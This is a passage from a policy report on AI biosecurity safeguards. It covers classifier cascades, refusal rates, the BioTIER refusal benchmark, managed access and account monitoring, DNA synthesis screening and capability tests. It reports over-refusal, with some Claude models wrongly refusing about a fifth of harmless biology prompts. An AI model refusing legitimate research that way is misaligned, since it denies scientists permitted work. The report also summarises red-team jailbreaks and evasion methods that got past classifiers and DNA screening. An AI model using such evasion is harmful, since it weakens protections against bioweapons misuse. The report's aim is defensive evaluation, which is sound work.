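| Probe that escalates to a combined probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final design costs much less to run. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, so cost is no longer a strong reason for a company with a hosted model to go without such a system, although building and testing one still takes skilled staff.

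The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the earlier design in the table, which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison, had a rate of only 0.073%. The final design's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. Most of the 87% drop therefore seems to come from other differences, such as the rules, the thresholds or the traffic sampled.

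The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Red teamers found one serious weakness in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found three or four, but a result of one or none would still occur about 12% of the time if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. They found no universal jailbreak for the final design, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two exchange classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

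Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions while applying two evasion methods. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get poor advice even after a successful jailbreak. But the researchers worried that, because one method lowered the score less than the other, someone could find a third that lowers it even less.

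### What other developers disclose

AI companies describe a model's tests and guardrails in a document called a system card, usually published with the model. The cards are hard to compare because companies measure different parts of their systems.

OpenAI also screens in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage is a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation is about biology, and only conversations on sensitive topics go on to a second check that costs more to run. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt instead. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attempt to deceive, but a topic filter sends many conversations with students and scientists to the second stage, which therefore has to be both accurate and affordable.

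The system card for GPT-5.5 describes the model's biological guardrails and how OpenAI tested them, and estimates how often the model gives answers that break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI notes that these estimates leave out its other layers of protection, and expects the rates in actual use to be lower. Anthropic's classifier studies measure how well such layers work, so the two companies' figures cannot be compared directly.

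OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. That could reduce false positives for everyone else, provided the company flags the right people. The overview gives no error rates for the biology classifiers.

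Whether a company applies such guardrails usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will strengthen them. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, and GPT‑5.5 Instant is the first model in its Instant series that it treats this way (*GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*). Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro did reach a lower alert threshold and that Google applied precautionary guardrails to both models.

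Company policies do not make the comparison much easier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies on managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often promised to develop guardrails without specifying what they would be. A low score means that outsiders have little to check, but it does not prove that a company's guardrails are weak, because the researchers assessed written commitments rather than practice.

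### Refusing dangerous biology without blocking science

BioTIER lets outsiders compare the models directly. Marshall and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built it to measure both kinds of mistake: answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones. If the test contained only dangerous questions, a model that refused everything would get full marks.

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of expert review. They fall into three sets:

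- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics. The researchers think models should refuse these for nearly everyone.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts on research that could be misused but that many scientists need. Models should refuse these for the general public and answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts that models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes are close to the boundary, and include harmless questions about virology, laboratory safety and biological weapons.

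Between April and July 2026, the researchers gave each of 52 models from ten developers every prompt ten times. A panel of three language models judged most of the responses. The panel counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what the user asked for, even with warnings attached.

Across the first two sets combined, models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, and several other Claude models refused more than 90%. Most full-sized models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series refused between about 65% and 75%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%.

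Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the models that refused the most dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused about 24% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 about 21%, mostly on topics close to dangerous ones. Other well-guarded Claude models refused between 10% and 14%. These models should rarely refuse a student's question about cell biology, but they might refuse a legitimate question from a virologist.

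The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that a developer can make a model refuse more dangerous prompts without making it refuse many more harmless ones. When the researchers tested it again on 2 July, it refused 73.5% of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, while its results on harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals now came from Google's systems around the model, whereas none had before, so Google appears to have added or tightened a separate guardrail.

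Over the same period, GPT-5.5's score fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and the score of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A system card describes a model at release, but a hosted model's guardrails can change within weeks without a new model name. Anyone who relies on these scores, including a government, would need to repeat the tests.

One company's strict refusals also do less good if its competitors' models answer. Only 10 of the 398 prompts in the first two sets drew consistent refusals from every model, and the most permissive model, which is open-weight, answered about 95% of them. Marshall and colleagues argue for a shared minimum standard, though they acknowledge that identical rules could give every model the same blind spots. One theme is already close to a shared blind spot, since most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

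BioTIER measures whether a model answers, but does not assess whether the answer is correct or useful to an attacker. A permissive model that knows little biology might help an attacker less than a stricter one that knows a lot. The test also uses single messages and no jailbreaks, so a high score does not guarantee that a model will withstand a determined attacker. Several AI companies helped cover development costs, although the researchers report that funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis.

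### Why most flags are false

Attackers are so rare among a model's users that even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a model receives 10 million messages, 10 of them malicious. (These numbers are only for illustration, since the true rate is unknown.) A classifier catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

True flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

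False flags: 9,999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Share of flags that are right: 9.5 ÷ 5,009.5 ≈ 0.2%

For every malicious message it flags, the classifier also flags more than 500 harmless ones.

Now add a second check on the flagged messages. It also catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's:

True flags: 9.5 × 0.95 ≈ 9

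False flags: 5,000 × 0.01 = 50

Share of flags that are right: 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

The second check has removed 99% of the false flags and lost, on average, about half a malicious message. It reads only about 5,000 messages instead of 10 million, so even if it cost 1,000 times as much per message as the first check, it would raise the total bill by only about half. The saving is greatest when people do the final review. At ten minutes a message, reviewing every flag from the first check would take about 835 hours, compared with about 10 hours for the 59 left after the second.

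As with any layered guardrails, the 15% figure holds only if the two checks make errors independently. If the second check always got 500 of the 5,000 false flags wrong, it would still flag those 500 and about 45 of the others, and fewer than 2% of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate already includes both its probe and its classifier, so the second check in this example would have to be an additional step, such as human review.

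A company can truthfully report a tiny refusal rate while legitimate biology researchers find its model frustrating to use, because false flags do not fall evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. If 1% of the 10 million messages came from biology researchers and all 5,000 false flags fell on them, the system would block 5% of their messages. A scientist who sent 20 messages a day would lose about one a day, while most other users would never notice the guardrail.

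Developers should also consider these numbers when deciding how to respond to a flag. Wrongly blocking an answer is a nuisance, though the user can often rephrase the question, but wrongly closing an account could interrupt months of research. If each message came from a different person, closing accounts based on the first check alone would shut out more than 500 innocent users for each malicious one. Using both checks would still shut out five or six. A single flag can justify withholding an answer, but action against a user needs more evidence, such as a pattern across many messages. Exempting vetted scientists from some of the blocks would also help, because they probably do much of the harmless work that classifiers flag.

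## Vetting users and monitoring accounts

A classifier that receives only a question can't distinguish a virologist from an attacker who asks the same thing. Under managed access, the developer also knows who is asking, so it can relax some guardrails for people it has vetted while keeping them in place for everyone else.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's scheme for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research, includes most of the usual vetting steps. An organisation applies through an authorised member, who verifies the organisation and describes its research and planned use of the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request access* says that during the model's preview period, applicants also had to pass a government ID check and give basic business information. The company looked for research with a clear public benefit,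 as well as sound governance and strict control over who could log in.

An approved organisation gets one of two levels of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research, which requires a further review, covers frontier biology and can include the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. That is reasonable if the Research review is thorough, but a mistake in that review could give the wrong people the most capable model under lighter monitoring.

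The organisation then does some of the vetting, because OpenAI cannot know every member of a laboratory. An administrator chooses which staff can use the model. The organisation must remove access from people who no longer need it and may not give access to outsiders. OpenAI's own check can therefore be undone if the organisation manages access carelessly.

Once people start using the model, OpenAI compares what they do with what their organisation said it would do. Its evidence includes classifier results, unusual signs at the account or organisation level, and information from the customer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Specialists may review activity that looks high-risk. If a vaccine group began asking about work far outside its application, OpenAI could ask for an explanation, or narrow or withdraw the group's access.

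### What approval unlocks

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 depends on vetting far more than OpenAI's public models do. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. The company calls managed access the model's "primary safeguard", and when it released the model in June 2026, it did not use automated monitors to block answers in real time. Scientists therefore avoid having legitimate answers blocked by mistake, but if someone misuses an approved account, monitoring may reveal it only after the model has answered.

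GPT-Rosalind-5.5's advantage in ability over the ordinary GPT-5.5 is fairly small. It scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. In medicinal chemistry the scores were 27.5% and 25.1%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. For many scientists, fewer refusals may matter more than the higher scores.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate scheme for its mainline models. In May 2026 OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for work such as outbreak modelling and detection. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Applicants have to explain how they will share their results, and OpenAI gives priority to those with a clear plan, according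 to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Mainline models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Rosalind 5.5, with stricter monitoring |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after further review | Rosalind models for frontier biology |
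| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind, but not for use inside the laboratory's own software |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and small or mid-sized companies in any country | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the laboratory's or company's own software |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers | Advanced biology capabilities in Claude Mythos 5.2 |

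Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can use, are the same model with different guardrails, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in those fields with the company's Opus models. AI researchers had objected when Fable 5 launched with this kind of rerouting, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. An update in August 2026 cut the rerouting of biology questions by about 85%, according to IntuitionLabs, a life-sciences software company.

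Anthropic has been working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs describes the verification programme as invite-only at the time of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can now apply.

Google DeepMind also vets users who want advanced capabilities and monitors accounts, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Dawn Bloxwich's team investigates suspicious activity across the company's models. The article does not give the criteria for approval or the number of people approved.

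### Managed access to design tools

Vetting could do more for biological design tools than for chat models, because users of design tools reveal so little about their purpose. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that screening a tool's inputs and outputs suits biology poorly, since nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They propose a three-tier system of checks on users, modelled on banks' rules for preventing money laundering. Banks have compliance departments and a legal duty to run such checks, but a university group that releases a design tool may have neither.

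Carter and Butchello (2026) offer such groups a procedure in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biosecurity. They drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. Under their plan, NTI says, only validated users could use the tools that add to biosecurity risk. The checks would be stricter for riskier tools, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026).

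Developers do not seem to restrict tools according to their risk at present. The survey of biological tools that Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

A working group of NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* focuses on design tools. One of its hardest problems is settling who counts as a legitimate user of sensitive training data and who gets to decide. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), a draft intended to inform the forum, had already raised both questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered them for their own models. If hundreds of tool developers each did the same, a scientist might have to prove their identity to every one of them, so a shared service for checking users would save a lot of work.

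The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which supports vaccine development, plans to use managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a collection of data and AI tools. CEPI intends to restrict each dataset or tool according to how easily someone could misuse it. The engine's users will include vaccine manufacturers, researchers and public-health officials around the world, so it should be a useful test of whether one system can serve very different institutions.

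### Watching accounts over time

Account monitoring is meant to detect problems that a check at sign-up cannot predict, such as a user misusing the model months later or someone else taking over the account. It can also use evidence that is too weak to justify blocking any single answer.

Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of a scientist's messages and correctly flags 10% of an attacker's, and that each person sends 100 messages a month. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If every flag is independent, the developer's choice of when to start a human review makes a large difference:

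| When a person reviews the account | Harmless scientists reviewed each month | Attackers reviewed each month |
|---|---|---|
| After one flag | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| After five flags | 0.016% | 98% |

Waiting for five flags spares almost all the scientists and misses very few attackers. The rule works less well against an attacker whose messages look more ordinary. If the classifier flagged only 2% of those messages, the rule would have about a 5% chance of catching that person in a given month.

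Real flags are not independent either, since a virologist whose daily work is close to a forbidden topic could trigger five in a morning. Vetting and monitoring help each other here, because a reviewer who knows that the account belongs to a virology laboratory, and what the laboratory said it would study, can clear most such cases quickly.

OpenAI's "safety context" system already combines safety signals from different conversations. The tests published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover self-harm and violence, where a single message often doesn't reveal what a user intends. Biological misuse may unfold over a longer period and in more technical language, so good results on those tests might not carry over to it.

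When automated systems find something suspicious, human reviewers help decide what to do. OpenAI can suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in "egregious cases", notify the police, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. A suspension is more effective under managed access, because the company knows which person and institution it has suspended. Reporting someone to the police is more serious, since a mistaken report could harm an innocent scientist long after the company has restored the account.

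Customers have to watch for misuse too. OpenAI requires organisations with biology access to its mainline models to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. An employer can notice possible signs of misuse that never appear in a conversation with the model, such as a researcher working on something nobody assigned.

### Sharing warnings between companies

In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including combat operations and weapons engineering, according to The Irish Times. The article mentions no biological weapons. The five companies behind these chatbots may each have held only part of the evidence, a problem that RAND's proposal for sharing warning signs is meant to solve.

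Companies can share information about methods or about people. A description of a new jailbreak helps every developer repair its guardrails and need not identify anyone. Account details are more sensitive, but a company would need them to recognise a user whom another company had suspended. They are hard to match unless both companies have verified who their users are.

Sharing suspensions can also spread mistakes. If five companies automatically followed one another's decisions, a scientist wrongly suspended by one would lose access to all five services. It would be safer for each company to respond to another's warning by checking its own records and deciding for itself. Even that requires a common standard of evidence and someone the scientist can appeal to. It also requires the companies to cooperate, which may be difficult when one is Chinese and the others are American.

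### What vetting costs researchers

Monitoring requires a developer to keep records that a scientist might prefer it to delete, such as conversations about an unpublished drug target, which can be commercially valuable. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself turn on Zero Data Retention. The company's enterprise privacy arrangements also do not automatically cover the academic plan. Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid, because a company that deleted every conversation immediately could not look for patterns across several months.

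Paperwork is hardest on small laboratories. On the biology-access form for OpenAI's mainline models, applicants declare whether they have misconduct policies, controls on insider risk and a named person who watches for insider threats. Most must also agree to cover certain costs if misuse of their access leads to a claim against OpenAI. A drug company has lawyers and security staff to handle these requirements, but in a laboratory of five people, the professor may have to be the administrator, the safety lead and the person watching for insider threats, which defeats much of the purpose of the controls.

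Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that vetting could "piggyback" on pharmaceutical companies' own protocols for handling dangerous materials, The Irish Times reports. That would save effort but favour organisations that already have such protocols. OpenAI has made some allowances for smaller groups. It offers an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account, and free places to academic laboratories.

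Those free places are for laboratories at US universities. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for US enterprise customers in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A university laboratory in Kenya or Peru still has to apply through the institutional route or seek a free place in Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI does not give detailed feedback to applicants it rejects from Rosalind Biodefense, so a laboratory rejected for weak paperwork may not learn what to fix. These barriers are unfair, and they are also a security problem because a laboratory in a poorer country may be the first to see a new outbreak.

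### Whether vetting stops anyone

There is very little public evidence that vetting and monitoring work. OpenAI's pages on its biology programmes name partners and give benchmark scores, but not the number of applicants it has approved or rejected, or the number of accounts it has closed for misuse. OpenAI promises in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) to publish high-level findings where this would not help attackers. Totals for approvals, rejections and account closures would be a good place to start.

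They would still be hard to interpret, because a rejected applicant may be a genuine scientist with poor security, and an attacker who decides not to apply leaves no record. Authorised testers could check the vetting more directly by applying on behalf of invented organisations, and the company could publish the share that were accepted. This red teaming of the application process would require no dangerous biology.

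Vetting probably works best against people who have no institution behind them. RAND's poorly resourced individual would struggle to produce a real laboratory with a safety lead and a record of research, but a state could supply all of these. Chan and colleagues also warn about insiders, who can get past verification and monitoring because they already have authorised access. A scientist who passed every check honestly and later turned to violence would look much like their colleagues until their use of the model changed.

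Vetting can't control who uses a model that has already been downloaded. Of the 57 advanced biological tools in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Anyone whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can try an open-weight model instead, so managed access withholds only what the restricted model can do beyond the best open one. If Maiwald and colleagues are right that open-weight models catch up within a few months, that protection may last only a few months for any given model. OpenAI hopes to use the time to build defences with trusted partners before less responsible people get similar capabilities. A few months might be enough to improve a DNA-screening program, but RAND expects its hardest measures to take more than four years.

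## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who avoids vetting by using an open-weight model still needs physical material. A biological design tool produces only a file of letters, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that the risk appears only once someone makes the protein. Laboratories commonly buy the DNA or RNA for this from specialist companies, which make it to the customer's sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), someone has to synthesise and test an AI design to learn whether it is useful. An attacker with a new design might therefore have to place several orders, each giving a supplier another chance to notice the threat.

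The supplier examines the order itself, so its check works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse.

Order screening does not cover pathogens that a laboratory already holds, and a laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier.

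Screening was voluntary at first. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private organisations had written screening software for DNA companies, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The early checks were patchy, and in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer.

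### From order to delivery

Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags a close match as a "sequence of concern". Some matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with safe ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that the 2024 US rules let suppliers exempt matching sequences that pose no known risk of disease or poisoning.

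The supplier also checks the customer. US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends checking that everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including the end user, is legitimate. This check is essential because a vaccine laboratory may need the viral gene that the software flags.

Doubtful cases go to a human expert. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in a report from the public radio station KBIA that companies can automate most of the screening. But when an order is a near match, a highly paid employee has to work out what the sequence is, who is ordering it and whether that person is allowed to have it.

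If the answers are satisfactory, the company fills the order. Otherwise it refuses and may report the customer to the authorities. It also keeps records, which can help investigators trace material long after delivery and so support the kind of deterrence RAND's strategy relies on.

Like AI companies, suppliers could share warnings. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for them to exchange data about potentially malicious customers. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* suggests that an independent body hold the data, so that no company could inspect its competitors' orders. It says Congress would probably have to provide the money.

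### Proteins redesigned by AI

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known hazards. AI design tools could undermine that approach because they can alter a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether openly available design software could produce versions of hazardous proteins that suppliers' screening software would miss.

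A Microsoft-led team worked with four DNA synthesis companies, according to Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the screening tools. The tools did not detect the variants reliably and missed thousands of them.

The team then helped to update the software. In a second trial the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. This is a clear improvement, but the 97% covers only part of the full set of variants, so it is not directly comparable with the thousands missed earlier, many of which might never have worked as proteins.

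The study was done entirely on computers, so it could not show that the resulting proteins would have been dangerous. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) later explored that question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins. It found evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

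Their own 2026 study gave four updated tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes. Of the other two, one struggled to detect hazardous sequences and the other wrongly flagged too many harmless ones, though alternative versions from the same providers did better. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, which gave the team access to tools in real use but also gives some of its members an interest in showing that the tools work. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because they have to apply for access to the detailed data, which could help an attacker.

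Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. The existing software would fail to detect working proteins with very little resemblance to known ones, but current tools appear largely unable to design them. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would judge a sequence by its likely function, starting with toxins because they are the easiest hazards to predict. No such system was ready for use in July 2026, so for now the customer check has to make up for some of what the software may miss.

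### The law in late 2026

Under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal research grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they did. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) or longer from April 2025, and 50 or longer from October 2026.

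On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also aimed to cover research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of US work on human pathogens.

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It will also have to verify customers, report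 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Two changes make the policy considerably stronger than the 2024 framework. NIST will use red teaming to check both the software and the suppliers, instead of relying on a company's own word. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

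But the policy did not widen coverage as the executive order sought. It still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A future administration can revise it, and NIST has to carry out its duties only if funding is available.

Legislation could fix the first two problems. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and apply the screening requirement to every supplier that sells to US or foreign customers. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

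Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with scientists, security experts and American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' signatures are stronger evidence of support than the AI companies', because the manufacturers would have to do the screening, while a law would give the AI companies added protection at little cost to them.

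Other governments are at different stages. The table draws on Mehta and Hopkins for the position outside the United States.

| Measure | Who it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they use | In full effect from October 2027 |
| US bill S. 3741 | Private as well as federally funded buyers | Not yet law |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
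| UK screening guidance | Suppliers and users | Voluntary since October 2024 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private-sector suppliers | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen. US rules can influence foreign companies because US buyers make about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from around half of global orders. That estimate is probably too optimistic for the November policy, which leaves out private buyers.

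### Why a careful supplier can lose business

A company that screens orders has to pay for software and expert staff, and its customers may have to answer questions and wait longer. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. Most of the benefit goes to people who never buy DNA, so customers have little reason to pay extra for screening.

Falling prices increase the disadvantage of companies that screen orders. Gronvall observes that genes keep getting cheaper to make while the cost of screening stays much the same. If screening cost $10 an order, for example, it would add 5% to an order that cost $200 to make, but 20% to one that cost $50.

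Tying screening to federal grants gives companies a commercial reason to do it, because those that don't screen lose access to a large group of customers. Gronvall supports the approach for this reason. But grant conditions have much less influence on a supplier that sells only to private customers. A law covering the whole domestic market would largely remove the advantage of not screening, though companies might still face cheaper competitors abroad. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, countries hesitate to regulate partly because they fear putting domestic companies at a disadvantage.

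Regulation can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that established suppliers could benefit at the expense of smaller ones. So although the industry's support for a mandate is useful evidence that screening is workable, it doesn't show that the burden would be fair.

It is uncertain how many suppliers screen orders today. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so. The count also gives tiny companies the same weight as market leaders, so the share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of companies that screen.

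Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic red teaming. If the second figure refers to the companies that screen, then at the minimum coverage about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order:

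0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

That would be progress, but the 72% protects against an attacker only if the attacker cannot tell which companies screen poorly. Sentinel's targets therefore include keeping enough uncertainty about which companies screen well. This target is hard to reconcile with the new US policy, under which the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest buyers need such a list. The best way to resolve the conflict would be to extend the rules to every supplier, because few companies would then screen poorly.

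### Free tools and who pays for them

Shared software can reduce the cost of screening for small suppliers. SecureDNA, based in Switzerland, offers a free, automated system that keeps orders private and also works with benchtop machines. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, offers the Common Mechanism, an open-source tool that suppliers can use and adapt instead of writing their own.

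Suppliers that use free screening software still have to pay someone to investigate flagged orders and check customers. But free software removes one of the main excuses for not screening, and it makes a legal mandate easier to justify for companies with only a few employees.

The tools themselves still need money. After the Wittmann study, Hindustan Times argued that someone has to fund regular updates, test them and make sure suppliers install them. A free tool brings in no sales revenue to cover that work. Philanthropy supports some of the field, and Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building the Common Mechanism, joined Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to run its DNA security programme. But Monrad and colleagues do not name the funders of either tool, so it is hard to judge how secure the tools' budgets are or how much the loss of one donor would harm them.

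Screening is likely to need more maintenance over time. Sentinel's team writes that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that advances in AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated. The team is working on software to screen shorter sequences and on better defences against AI-assisted evasion. Nobody is clearly responsible for other necessary work. As far as the team can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, even though the new US policy depends on those machines blocking unauthorised jobs.

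## Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon

The value of these guardrails depends on how much a model without them could help an attacker. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use three substitutes: sets of questions, longer tasks on a computer, and trials in which people do harmless work in a real laboratory. So far, the more realistic tests have given less alarming results, but researchers disagree about whether that is still true of the newest models.

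### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers can put to each new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the most widely used in this field, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio designed it to cover practical know-how as well as textbook facts. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the top human virologists.

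The UK AI Security Institute has its own sets of open-ended questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions, while the best models scored up to 60% higher (roughly 61%). On questions about failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher (about 83%). In mid-2025 a model also beat experts for the first time at solving laboratory problems from photographs.

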